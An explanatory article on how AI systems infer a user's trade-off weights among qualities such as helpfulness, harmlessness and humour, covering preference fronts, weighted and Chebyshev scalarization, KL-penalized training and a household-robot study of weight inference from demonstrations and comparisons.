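# Inferring a user's trade-off weights to choose a point on a preference front

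## Reward dimensions, preference fronts and weight vectors

Inferring a user's trade-off weights means estimating, from their choices or words, how much they value each quality of an AI system's output. These qualities often conflict. Detailed help can include something risky, a very cautious assistant leaves questions unanswered, and a joke takes up space that could have gone to advice. People disagree about the right balance, so using one balance for everyone serves some users badly.

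Suppose Ana and Ben each have to give a toast at a wedding. Both are terrified and ask the same assistant whether a drink beforehand would help. Ana wants practical advice, while Ben mostly wants to laugh. The table lists four possible answers, with invented scores out of ten.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a detailed plan that allows one drink | 9 | 5 | 2 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
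| B: cautious advice against alcohol | 5 | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| C: a comic pep talk | 4 | 6 | 9 | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| D: a vague paragraph | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The *reward dimensions* in this example are helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, qualities of an answer that are each scored separately. The scores often come from a reward model, a network trained to imitate human ratings. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained one partly on 37,000 responses that people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

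No user has a reason to choose answer D over A, because A scores the same on harmlessness and humour and higher on helpfulness. Any switch between A, B and C lowers at least one score, so their scores make up the *preference front*, also called the Pareto front, which is the set of attainable score combinations in which no dimension can improve without another getting worse.

To choose a point on the front, the assistant needs a *weight vector*, a list with one number per dimension for how much that dimension counts. The numbers are usually non-negative and sum to one. Mathematicians call the set of all such vectors a simplex; for three dimensions it is a triangle, and each corner stands for a person who cares about a single quality. Ana's vector is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), in the order of the table's columns, and Ben's is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Multiplying each score by its weight and adding gives the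 *weighted sum*. For Ana, answer A comes to 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.1, the highest total in her column, while Ben's best answer is C. A third user, Carla, with weights (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), would do best with B, at 7.6. (Some fronts also contain points that come first under no weighted sum at all.)

With so few answers to choose from, the exact weights matter only near the point where the best answer changes. If Ana's weight on humour stays at 0.1 and weight moves from helpfulness to harmlessness, A remains her best answer until the weight on harmlessness reaches about 0.44. The scale of the scores can matter more. If humour scores ran to 100 instead of 10, Ana's small weight on humour would be enough to put the comic pep talk first. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, guard against this by converting each score to the number of standard deviations it lies above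 or below that dimension's average.

Votes from real users show that such differences in taste are common. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) studied 128,317 votes on Arena, a website where visitors see two anonymous answers to their own prompt and pick one. Accuracy counted most on average, but users differed widely in how much they valued it, and they also differed over length and tables. The researchers then compared ways of picking one answer from the responses of ten models. They measured success by *win rate*, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which the judge prefers a method's output. Picking by the prompt alone had a 54% win rate against always serving the single best model, and picking by both the prompt and the user's tastes had a 65% win rate. These percentages are predictions from the fitted model of taste,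 not counts of new votes, and they assume that the system already knows the user's tastes.

### How a model accepts weights

The most direct way to serve Ana and Ben is to train a separate model for each weight vector, but this quickly takes a lot of computation. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, needed about 102 hours of GPU time to train a small language model for eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness. Designs that need less computation let the user set the weights after training, and they fall into three families.

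A *weight-conditioned model* reads the weight vector as part of its input. Lee and colleagues write the weights into the prompt before the user's question, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". At each training step, a program draws a weight vector, adds it to the prompt, scores the model's answer on every dimension and rewards the model with the weighted sum of the scores, using those weights. Over time, the program increasingly draws the balances that the model currently handles worst. One training run of about nine hours covered the whole range of weights. When the researchers asked the trained model about animals to hunt for fun, with all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and bears, among others. At equal weights it added advice to check local laws and get a licence, and with all the weight on harmlessness it refused. Wang and colleagues also put the weights in the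 prompt, but their vectors have entries that may be negative and whose squares sum to one, so that (0.8, −0.6) rewards helpfulness and penalises verbosity.

Mixing specialists applies the user's weights when the model is built, rather than through the prompt. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) train one specialist per reward dimension, all from the same starting model, and then average the specialists' parameters in proportions that the user chooses. A model has billions of these parameters, which machine-learning papers also call "weights", while a user has one trade-off weight per dimension. Averaging works because the parameters of specialists that start from the same model stay close enough for the blend to behave sensibly. The proportions, called *merge coefficients*, are often the user's trade-off weights, although Shen and colleagues point out that accurate weights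 do not guarantee the intended trade-off in the merged model.

Reweighting during decoding keeps the specialists separate and combines their predictions as the text is generated. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives every candidate a probability. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) raise each specialist's probability to the power of that specialist's weight, multiply the results and choose the token with the highest product. Suppose a helpfulness specialist gives one word a probability of 0.5 and another 0.2, while a harmlessness specialist gives them 0.1 and 0.6. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the products are 0.36 and 0.25, so the method chooses the first word. Swapping the weights changes the products to 0.14 and 0.48, so it chooses the second.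 With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, this method earned 12.8% more reward overall than averaging parameters, but it has to run every specialist at every step. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a newer variant that leaves one language model unchanged and steers it with reward models that score the unfinished text.

In each of these designs, the user supplies the weight vector. Few people could say whether humour counts for 0.1 or 0.25 of what they want from an assistant, and a wrong weight can produce a refusal instead of a useful answer. Methods for applying weights are thus much more developed than methods for finding them.

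### From choices to weights

Most people find it easier to compare two answers than to state numbers. A *pairwise comparison* is one such question: which of these two outputs do you prefer? To draw conclusions about weights from the reply, a system needs an assumption about how weights produce choices. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(β w·(r(A) − r(B))), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

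Here r(A) and r(B) are the lists of scores for the two answers, w is the weight vector, and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add". The formula turns the difference between two weighted sums into a probability. Zermelo documented the model in 1928, and Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023). A close relative of the model is used to rank chess players.

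Ana's totals for A and B differ by 1.1, so with β = 1 the chance that she picks A is sigmoid(1.1), or 75%. β expresses the *noise level*, meaning how reliably a person's choices follow their weights. At β = 3 Ana would pick A 96% of the time, and at β = 0.2 only 55%. Shen and colleagues instead use a temperature τ, equal to 1/β, so a high temperature means erratic choices. Without the rule that weights sum to one, doubling every weight and halving β would leave all predictions the same, so no amount of data could distinguish the scale of the weights from β.

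Now run the formula backwards. A stranger prefers A to B, and the system knows only the scores. A has four points more than B on helpfulness, four fewer on harmlessness and one fewer on humour, so A has the higher weighted sum exactly when

4 × (helpfulness weight) > 4 × (harmlessness weight) + (humour weight).

The weight vectors for which the two sides are equal form a straight line across the triangle of possible vectors. Ana's vector lies on one side of this line, and Ben's and Carla's lie on the other. The stranger's vector is probably on Ana's side, but the choice reveals little about where on that side it lies. With four dimensions, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron and the line becomes a plane. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) puts the limit at one bit of information per comparison, and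 many comparisons yield much less. For example, A and D differ only in helpfulness, so Ana, Ben and Carla would all lean towards A, and their replies would hardly distinguish them. A system that can ask only a few questions therefore has to choose them carefully.

People sometimes choose by mistake, so a single choice can't rule out the weight vectors on the far side of the line. Many systems therefore keep a *posterior*, a probability distribution over possible weight vectors given the user's answers. The calculation starts from a prior, the distribution before any answers, and multiplies the probability of each vector by the chance that a person with those weights would have made the observed choice. Suppose the stranger has the same weights as Ana, Ben or Carla, with equal probability at the start. At β = 1, the chances of choosing A over B are 75% for Ana's weights, 35% for Ben's and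 11% for Carla's. Rescaling these to sum to one gives a posterior of 62%, 29% and 9%. If the stranger then also prefers A to C, the posterior becomes 92%, 2% and 6%. A real system does the same calculation over all the weight vectors in the triangle.

The assumed noise level affects how fast the posterior narrows. If the system had assumed β = 3, the first choice alone would have raised the probability of Ana's vector to 87%, which is reasonable for a careful reader but overconfident for someone clicking in a hurry. The system often can't wait for more answers. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that one person's interactions with a system are frequently too few to learn much from.

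Researchers can't observe a real person's true weights, so they often test these methods on a *simulated user*, a program or language model that answers comparisons in a person's place. Shen and colleagues use two kinds. In one, a language model reads a written description of a persona and picks the answer that persona would like. In the other, a program scores answers under hidden weights, which can be compared directly with the estimated ones. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a work on image generation, fitted weights on five dimensions to the choices of five users with hidden weights and measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The score was 0.990 for one user with concentrated tastes and 0.869 for another who valued all five dimensions equally. A score of 0.869 still allows large errors in individual weights. An estimate of 0.43 on one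 dimension and 0.14 on each of the others, when every true weight is 0.20, would score about the same.

Win rates measure whether the user likes the resulting answers, and they depend on how ties are counted. Shen and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and report a "decided" win rate, which is wins divided by wins plus losses. Ten wins, five losses and five ties give 67% by that rule, but 62.5% if a tie counts as half a win. In their tests with written personas, the same language model gives the feedback and judges the final outputs. A high win rate in those tests is good evidence that the method has learned the simulated user's taste, but weaker evidence that it would learn a real person's.

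### Origins in decision making and robotics

In the 1970s, researchers in multi-criteria decision making were already trying to help people choose among plans with several competing goals. In *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem* (1976), Zionts and Wallenius proposed asking the decision maker yes-or-no questions about trade-offs. They assumed that the replies reflected an unstated utility function (the person's own value for each combination of results), at its simplest a weighted sum, and they proved that the procedure converges. Kaliszewski and Zionts explain the mechanism in *A generalization of the Zionts-Wallenius multiple criteria decision making algorithm* (2004). Each preference for one plan over another becomes an inequality on the weights, like the one for A and B above, and a weight vector that satisfies all the inequalities so far generates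 the next plan to compare. They infer the weights indirectly because many decision makers cannot or do not want to state their value function. However, because the weights must satisfy every inequality, one mistaken reply can permanently exclude the true weights. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues applied comparisons to robotics, using a probability distribution over the candidate reward functions. People struggle to demonstrate a difficult manoeuvre or score it numerically, so the researchers showed them two trajectories at a time and chose each pair to eliminate as much of the remaining space of candidates as possible. In simulated driving, this found the desired reward faster than questions chosen without that aim, and the researchers then ran a study with real people. Bıyık and colleagues say that most later robotics methods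 kept the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of hand-coded features, which they consider too restrictive for many human preferences.

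## Whether a weighted sum can reach the point a user wants

Accurate weights help a user only if some weight vector leads to the output they want, and for some outputs no weight vector does. Suppose Dana also has to give a toast and wants both advice and fun in the reply. The assistant has three new answers to choose from, each scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and humour. A is a dry plan and scores (1, 0). B is a string of jokes and scores (0, 1). C gives a few tips and a joke, and scores (0.4, 0.4). All three lie on the preference front.

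Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on humour. The weighted sum is w for A, 1 − w for B and 0.4 for C. At least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or more, so no choice of weights ranks C first, even though Dana wants C.

### Supported and unsupported points

A point on the front is *supported* if it is best for some weighted sum. A and B are supported, but C is not. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, explain the difference geometrically. On a graph of helpfulness against humour, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. The best answer is the last attainable point the line touches as it slides outwards. C lies below the straight segment between A and B, so the line always passes C before it reaches the last attainable point. If C scored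 (0.6, 0.6) instead, it would lie above the segment, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would make it the best answer.

If the attainable score combinations form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, then every point on the front maximizes some weighted sum with non-negative weights that are not all zero. This is because the score combinations that are higher than a given front point in every dimension also form a convex set. None of them is attainable, so a straight line (or, with more dimensions, a plane or hyperplane) separates the two sets. The slope of that line gives the weights.

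Conversely, for a set of any shape, any point that maximizes a weighted sum with only positive weights lies on the front, as Lee and colleagues note. If one weight is zero, the point may be worse than it could be on the ignored dimension, because improving that dimension doesn't increase the sum.

### Chebyshev scalarization

Three separate answers do not form a convex set, so selecting C requires a rule other than a weighted sum. *Chebyshev scalarization* picks the answer whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. Suppose the ideal point is (1, 1) and both qualities have a weight of 0.5. A has no shortfall in helpfulness and a shortfall of 1 in humour, so its largest weighted shortfall is 0.5. B's is also 0.5. C falls short by 0.6 on both qualities, which gives a largest weighted shortfall of 0.3, so the rule picks C. It does this for any w between 0.375 and 0.625.

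*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) treats the two rules as the ends of one family. Each rule in the family raises every weighted shortfall to the power p, adds the results, takes the p-th root and picks the answer with the smallest total. At p = 1, that is the answer with the highest weighted sum. As p grows, the largest weighted shortfall counts for more, and in the limit it alone determines the choice. For Dana's three answers at equal weights, C overtakes A and B at a p of about 1.36, so a mild penalty on lopsided answers is enough to select C.

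Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that Chebyshev scalarization can find every point on the front, whether or not the attainable set is convex. However, the rule can't distinguish C from an answer that scores (0.4, 0.9), because both have the same largest shortfall at equal weights. Taking a maximum also creates kinks that make training by small steps harder, so researchers often use a smoothed version. Finally, the weights multiply shortfalls rather than scores, so weights fitted to someone's choices under the weighted-sum model may select the wrong answer under the Chebyshev rule.

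How much the extra reach matters depends on the task. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of city-planning problems in which a program divides limited resources among competing needs. Jiang, Wang and colleagues deliberately gave some of the problems non-convex fronts. They ran each trained planner without randomness and used smoothed Chebyshev scalarization to approximate those fronts. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which is about improving the software that surrounds an AI agent, points out that the extra reach brings nothing when the objectives hardly conflict. On one of its benchmarks, the front contained only two designs in the early rounds, and in the last round a single design was best on both objectives.

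### The case against weighted sums in alignment

In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that weighted sums misrepresent what users want from language models. They consider training on a stored set of responses scored by reward models. If the front of these responses is concave, meaning that it bends inwards as it does from A through C to B, only the endpoints can have the highest weighted sum, never the compromises between them. They add that responses with the same weighted sum can suit very different preferences. At equal weights, for example, A and B both score 0.5, and a model trained on both learns conflicting behaviour.

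Their method replaces the weighted sum with a ray. The ray starts at the ideal point, which combines the highest score in the data on each dimension, and passes through a compromise point that depends on the weights. For example, a weight of 0.5 on humour places the compromise point halfway between the lowest and highest humour scores. For Dana's answers at equal weights, the ray runs from (1, 1) through (0.5, 0.5), and it passes through C. The method fine-tunes the model on responses close to both the front and the ray, then repeats this step with new responses from the tuned models. It outperformed five other methods in tests on two alignment tasks. The method also discards low-scoring data, so these results don't show how much of the improvement comes from handling concave fronts. Gu and colleagues say only that such fronts may arise in alignment, and they illustrate the problem with a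 schematic drawing.

Lu, Wang and colleagues extend the objection to models that learn from their own answers during training. They conclude that no fixed set of weights can find the best trade-offs, because the answers are partly random and the model's average scores depend very non-linearly on its parameters.

### Averages over random answers

Choosing between answers at random can also remove the problem. If the assistant tosses a fair coin and gives A on heads and B on tails, its scores average (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both qualities, so C is not on the front of averages. A biased coin can produce any average on the segment between A and B, and mixing in C can produce any average in the triangle with corners A, B and C. A triangle is convex, so the theorem applies, and every point on the front of averages is supported.

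Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this holds not only for coin tosses but also for policies, which are rules for choosing actions, in tasks that involve a series of decisions. If policies may choose at random, the attainable averages form a convex set. For more than a decade, they write, researchers had believed that the averages form irregular shapes, and this was the main reason for thinking that weighted sums miss part of the front. Qiu and colleagues showed that the set has flat faces and that weighted sums can still miss points on the front if every policy must be deterministic.

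A weighted sum cannot reliably pick out a point inside a flat face of the front. At w = 0.5, every coin between A and B earns the same weighted sum, so the fair coin is supported, but a system that maximizes the sum could return any of them. At w = 0.51, the best policy always gives A. Chebyshev scalarization with an ideal point of (1, 1) avoids this by selecting the coin that gives A with probability w. Lu, Herman and Yu keep the weighted sum and add a bonus for spreading probability over several actions. The bonus gives each weight vector a single best policy, which changes gradually with the weights. Their algorithm matched or beat the best existing methods on several simulated robot tasks, and its results varied little between runs.

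None of this helps Dana, who needs one reply. The coin gives her either a dry plan or a string of jokes, and the balanced average describes neither. The average is a reasonable measure for someone who uses the assistant every day and is happy with a joke half the time. Even without a coin, a model that answers half its prompts in the style of A and half in the style of B also averages (0.5, 0.5) over those prompts.

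### Training with a KL penalty

Developers usually train language models with a term that works much like the bonus of Lu, Herman and Yu. It is a charge for drifting away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. The size of the drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. Training then maximizes the average weighted sum minus β times the KL divergence. (This β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the noise level β in the Bradley–Terry model.) The best possible model has a simple formula:

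π_w(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(w·r(y) / β).

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of answer y, π_w(y) is the new probability under weight vector w, and ∝ means that the results need rescaling to sum to one. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a formula of the same form for general learning problems. Lee and colleagues point out that Shi and colleagues' decoding method, which multiplies the specialists' probabilities, approximates this ideal model.

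Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability, and β is 0.1. At equal weights, the weighted sums are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so the exponentials are e⁵, e⁵ and e⁴, or about 148, 148 and 55. After rescaling, the model gives A and B 42.2% of the time each, and C about 15.5%. C keeps some probability because the penalty discourages the model from dropping any answer completely. C's share would fall to 6% at β = 0.05, and it approaches zero as β does. With a uniform reference, C is never the most likely answer, whatever the weights. But if the reference model wrote C three times as often as A or B, C would stay slightly ahead of both at β = 0.1 and equal weights.

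In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) show that sweeping the weights reaches the whole front when the scores include the KL penalty. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each situation. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, this is the list of answer probabilities. The average scores are linear in the occupancy measure, and the KL penalty is strongly convex in it. An equal mix of two policies therefore has penalized scores at least as high as the average of the two policies' penalized scores. This means that no part of the front bends inwards, so every point on it is best for some weight vector. Each weight vector also has exactly one best policy.

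Jiang, Huang and Chen subtract the penalty from every objective, so the front in this result consists of penalized scores. The fair coin between A and B averages 0.5 on each quality, but its penalty for never giving C is about 0.04, which leaves 0.459. The trained model averages 0.484, and its penalty is less than 0.01, which leaves 0.476. The coin is therefore better until the penalty is subtracted. A user who doesn't care about staying close to the reference model might prefer a point that the sweep never reaches at that β.

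Gu and colleagues are therefore right about single responses, while Jiang, Huang and Chen are right about the averages of an ideally trained model that answers at random. The objection from concave fronts applies to an assistant that writes ten candidates and returns the one with the highest weighted sum, since that assistant would never choose C over A and B. The objection is much weaker against methods that optimize a model's average scores, although Gu and colleagues direct it at most of those too. They define their own objectives as averages over a model's answers, and a concave front of stored responses does not imply a concave front of averages.

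### When training falls short of the front

These guarantees assume that a model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the best one. Real training often stops well below the front. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways of combining objectives while training language models to solve maths problems accurately, concisely and clearly. On one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine made the answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, and the ninth failed to learn. The eight included a smoothed version of Chebyshev scalarization, so replacing the weighted sum did not prevent the loss of accuracy. On the similarly sized Qwen3-1.7B-Base, under the same procedure, seven of the nine improved all three qualities and only the plain weighted sum lost accuracy.

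In Lu and Jiang's explanation, the effect of a training step depends on the answers the model currently writes. A small step raises a quality if, among those answers, it tends to rise with the combined score, and lowers it if it tends to fall. Brevity is easy to learn and can dominate the combined score early on, and accuracy then suffers even if another model could be both brief and accurate. Training can also stall when the model starts out giving the best answer very little probability. Their remedy raises the weight of any quality whose link to the combined score becomes too weak. On a standard set of maths problems, final accuracy was 0.435 with this remedy and 0.358 with fixed weights. The weights that steer training well can therefore differ from the weights that describe the user.

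The experiments of Lu, Wang and colleagues fit this explanation better than their own argument about concave fronts. One of their methods keeps the user's weights but multiplies the weighted sum by a larger factor whenever the model extends the front found so far. With extra weight on accuracy and one of the three training algorithms they tried, accuracy rose from 0.789 to 0.805, average answer length fell from 837 to 827 tokens, and clarity improved slightly. With nearly equal weights, answers also became shorter, but accuracy and clarity fell a little. Multiplying every answer's weighted sum by the same factor doesn't change which answers score highest, so it can't make an unsupported point the best one, and the gains more likely come from better progress during training.

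A weight-conditioned model can also miss the front because it has to learn many trade-offs at once. Lee and colleagues found that drawing mostly balanced weights during training worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but made the front collapse for humour and helpfulness. Drawing more extreme weights restored it. A user of the collapsed model could state accurate weights and still get much the same answer as everyone else.

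### Equal steps in weight, unequal steps along the front

Even an ideally trained model can respond surprisingly to the weights. The table shows the best model for Dana's three answers at different weights, again with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference.

| Weight on helpfulness | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average helpfulness | Average humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
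| 0.6 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 93.6% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 98.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 99.3% | 0.03% | 0.7% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Moving the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 removes more than two thirds of the humour, while moving it from 0.8 to 0.9 changes almost nothing. Jiang, Huang and Chen call the rate of change the *traversal speed*, which is the distance that the model moves along the front for each unit of weight. For a choice among fixed answers it is

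speed(w) = (1/β) × √(w² + (1 − w)²) × variance of (r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are an answer's two scores and the variance is over the answers that the model gives at weight w. The speed is high where the model still divides its probability between very different answers, and low once it has settled on one kind. In the example it is about 6.0 at w = 0.5 and 0.07 at w = 0.9, more than eighty times slower. A smaller β concentrates the movement in an even narrower range of weights.

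A weight of 0.5 gives the middle of the front here only because the example is symmetrical. Suppose the reference model usually gives plain advice, writing A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. At equal weights, the trained model then averages 0.87 for helpfulness and 0.12 for humour. To get equal amounts of both, a user would need to set the weight on helpfulness to about 0.40. A slider set to the centre therefore may not produce a balanced assistant, and a small error in an inferred weight changes the model's behaviour much more at some weights than at others.

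Lee and colleagues credit Das and Dennis with showing, in 1997, that evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced points. To correct this, Jiang, Huang and Chen choose the weights by distance along the front. Their algorithm, SURF, starts with evenly spaced weights, trains a model briefly at each one and measures the distances between neighbouring results. From these it estimates what fraction of the way along the front each weight's result lies, then picks new weights that should divide the front into equal parts. It repeats these steps, starting each round from the models it already has. The same estimate can be used to convert a request such as "a quarter of the way from funny to helpful" into a weight. SURF was tested on Deep Sea Treasure, a simple game that trades the value of a treasure against the time to reach it. The largest gap between neighbouring points was 17 times the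 smallest with evenly spaced weights, and 1.45 times with SURF.

They also tested SURF by training the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. One reward model scored the summary's quality and another scored its faithfulness to the post. The KL penalty had a strength of 0.05. Evenly spaced weights and SURF received the same amount of training. SURF reduced the unevenness of the gaps, measured as their standard deviation divided by their mean, from 0.65 to 0.30. Hypervolume, the area of the score graph that the points on the front dominate, rose from 3.76 to 4.03, while averaging specialists' parameters reached 0.75. Leaving the penalty out of the scores hardly changed the comparison.

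The evidence that the points are more evenly spaced is stronger than the evidence that the front is better. The hypervolumes varied by more than 0.3 between batches of 64 test prompts, more than the difference between the two methods. The ratio of the largest gap to the smallest fell from 5.9 to 2.9, but with a standard deviation of 5.4. The task may also be easy. When Lee and colleagues trained on summary quality and faithfulness for Reddit posts, their two reward models scored responses almost independently, which left little trade-off to trace.

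### Users whose utility is not a weighted sum

A weighted sum can also describe someone's values poorly, even if it can reach every point on the front. It counts the fifth joke in a reply as much as the first, but many people's utility functions have diminishing returns. Suppose Dana's utility is the square root of the helpfulness score plus the square root of the humour score. A and B are then worth 1 each, and C is worth 1.26. The fair coin between A and B is worth 1 on average, because either answer is worth 1. But if the square roots apply to the average scores, the coin is worth 1.41, which is more than C. The choice between C and the coin therefore depends on whether Dana judges each answer separately or the mix over time.

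Thresholds cause a similar problem. Suppose a user wants the most helpful assistant whose humour averages at least 0.3. The right weight on helpfulness is about 0.55 with the uniform reference model and about 0.44 with the reference model that prefers plain advice. No single weight vector expresses the user's preference for both models, so weights inferred with one would be wrong for the other. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use welfare functions that reward a fair balance between objectives, including concave ones, which have diminishing returns. They learn a set of policies because a policy trained for one user's preferences does not generalise to users with different ones.

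Utilities of this kind also cause errors when a system infers weights from comparisons. Suppose Dana picks C over A, then picks C over B. If her utility were a weighted sum, the first choice would put her weight on helpfulness below 0.4, and the second would put it above 0.6. The method of Zionts and Wallenius, which keeps only the weights consistent with every reply, would have none left. A Bradley–Terry model would treat the contradiction as noise and fit equal weights, because they make the two choices jointly most likely. An assistant that picked the highest weighted sum would then give Dana A or B, both of which she rejected. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct this mistake, because it comes from the assumed form of the utility. Preferential Bayesian optimization avoids it by learning the utility without assuming a weighted sum.

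## Promptable Behaviors: demonstrations, comparisons and instructions compared on one robot

Many systems use a weighted sum despite its limits and focus on finding the weights. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. The researchers trained a simulated household robot to accept any weight vector, then froze the model and inferred weights for it in three ways: from a person steering the robot, from a person's choices between recorded runs, and from a written instruction that ChatGPT turned into numbers.

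### The robot and its objectives

The robot has to find a given type of object, such as an apple, in an unfamiliar house. It receives only colour camera images and has six actions: move ahead, turn left, turn right, look up, look down and declare that it has finished. A run lasts at most 500 steps and succeeds if the robot finishes within a metre of the object and has it in view.

Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2024) score how the robot searches on five reward dimensions, which they explain in *Supplementary Material for Promptable Behaviors*. Time efficiency subtracts 0.01 points per step. Path efficiency depends on the robot's distance from the object and encourages a direct route. House exploration adds 0.1 points for each new location until the object comes into view, and object exploration adds points for each new item the robot sees. Safety subtracts points in cramped places where the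 robot could hit something or get stuck. The robot also gets 10 points for finding the object, whatever the weights, because every user wants the search to succeed.

The robot is a weight-conditioned model, and each training run used a new random weight vector, with all vectors equally likely. Training took 130 million steps in 10,000 simulated houses.

Promptable Behaviors then tested the model with a weight of 0.5 on one objective and 0.125 on each of the others. With the extra weight on house exploration, runs averaged 159 steps and 68% succeeded. With it on time efficiency, they averaged 52 steps and 56% succeeded. With it on safety, they also averaged 52 steps, and 50% succeeded. Quite different weights can produce similar behaviour, which makes it harder to infer the weights from behaviour.

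To test the inference methods, the researchers collected demonstrations and choices from real people for five scenarios, including one where the user is late for a meeting and another where it is midnight and a child is asleep. Human experts wrote a weight vector for each scenario, and the researchers used cosine similarity to measure how closely the inferred vector matched it.

### Inferring weights from one demonstration

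A demonstration is a run in which a person steers the robot. At every step, the frozen model can compute how likely it would have been to take the person's action under any given weights. The system searches for the weight vector that makes the whole sequence of actions most likely, by minimizing

L(w) = −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ; w).

Here aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is everything the camera has shown up to then, and π is the model's probability for that action under weights w. Suppose the model would take a narrow shortcut with probability 0.6 under weights that favour speed and 0.2 under weights that favour safety. If the person takes the shortcut, the odds of the speed weights over the safety weights triple.

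The search begins from several weight vectors, including equal weights. It adjusts each one in small steps until L stops falling, then averages the results. The model stays fixed and only the five weights change, so the method is faster than traditional inverse reinforcement learning, which learns the reward function behind a person's behaviour.

One demonstration gave a cosine similarity of 0.707. The inferred weights were fairly even, and Hwang and colleagues suggest this is because several similar weight vectors can explain the same run. Averaging the results of several searches probably evens out the weights further.

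The method also assumes that people steer as the trained model would, so someone who hesitates because the controls are unfamiliar looks like someone who doesn't mind wasting time. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024) deal with imperfect demonstrations in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* by including them in the training data. They simulate an agent with known weights, make it act badly some of the time, and train a neural network to predict the weights from its behaviour. On three simple simulated tasks, their approach was faster and more accurate than two earlier methods, and it remained accurate when the demonstrations were imperfect.

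### Comparing single runs and groups of runs

In a pairwise comparison, the user watches two runs and picks the better one, or skips the question if the two look too similar. The system finds the weight vector that makes the user's choices most likely under the Bradley–Terry model, with β fixed at 1. This gives a single estimate rather than a posterior.

This method needed many answers. Cosine similarity was 0.369 after 10 answers, 0.358 after 50, 0.587 after 200 and 0.897 after 500. The inferred weights were also extremely uneven, with a Gini index of 0.800 however many answers the user gave. For five weights, the ordinary Gini index has this value only when one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the method seems to have put all the weight on a single objective each time.

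The fixed β is a likely cause. Two runs that differ by 50 steps differ by only 0.5 points in time efficiency, so under the formula even a user who cares only about time would pick the faster run just 62% of the time. Real users probably choose more consistently than that. The fit can match their consistency only by increasing the differences in weighted score. Because the weights must sum to one, it does this by moving all the weight to the objective that best separates the chosen runs from the rejected ones.

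In *group comparison*, the user chooses between two groups of runs. The system picks two separate regions of the weight space, for example one that favours safety and one that favours direct routes, and records the same number of runs with weights from each. After the user chooses a group, the system discards the region that produced the other group and repeats with new regions. At the end, it searches the remaining space and picks the weight vector that best explains the user's answers.

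As in the method of Zionts and Wallenius, one wrong answer can permanently remove the user's true weights. Larger groups reduce this risk because a misleading run has less influence. Hwang and colleagues prove that if a group needs to win two thirds of the matched pairs, the chance of discarding the correct region is at most 5% with five runs per group. The proof assumes that the user follows the Bradley–Terry model and that the scores of the paired runs differ by set amounts. Under the same assumptions, a single pair could mislead the user up to 33% of the time, and groups of two up to 11%.

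In the experiment, however, groups of two did best, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.935 after 25 answers, compared with 0.862 for groups of five after 10 answers. Both group sizes required the user to watch 100 runs, the same number as 50 pairwise comparisons, but gave much better results. Grouping may not explain the whole improvement, because the method also chooses contrasting weights for the two groups and limits the final fit to the remaining region.

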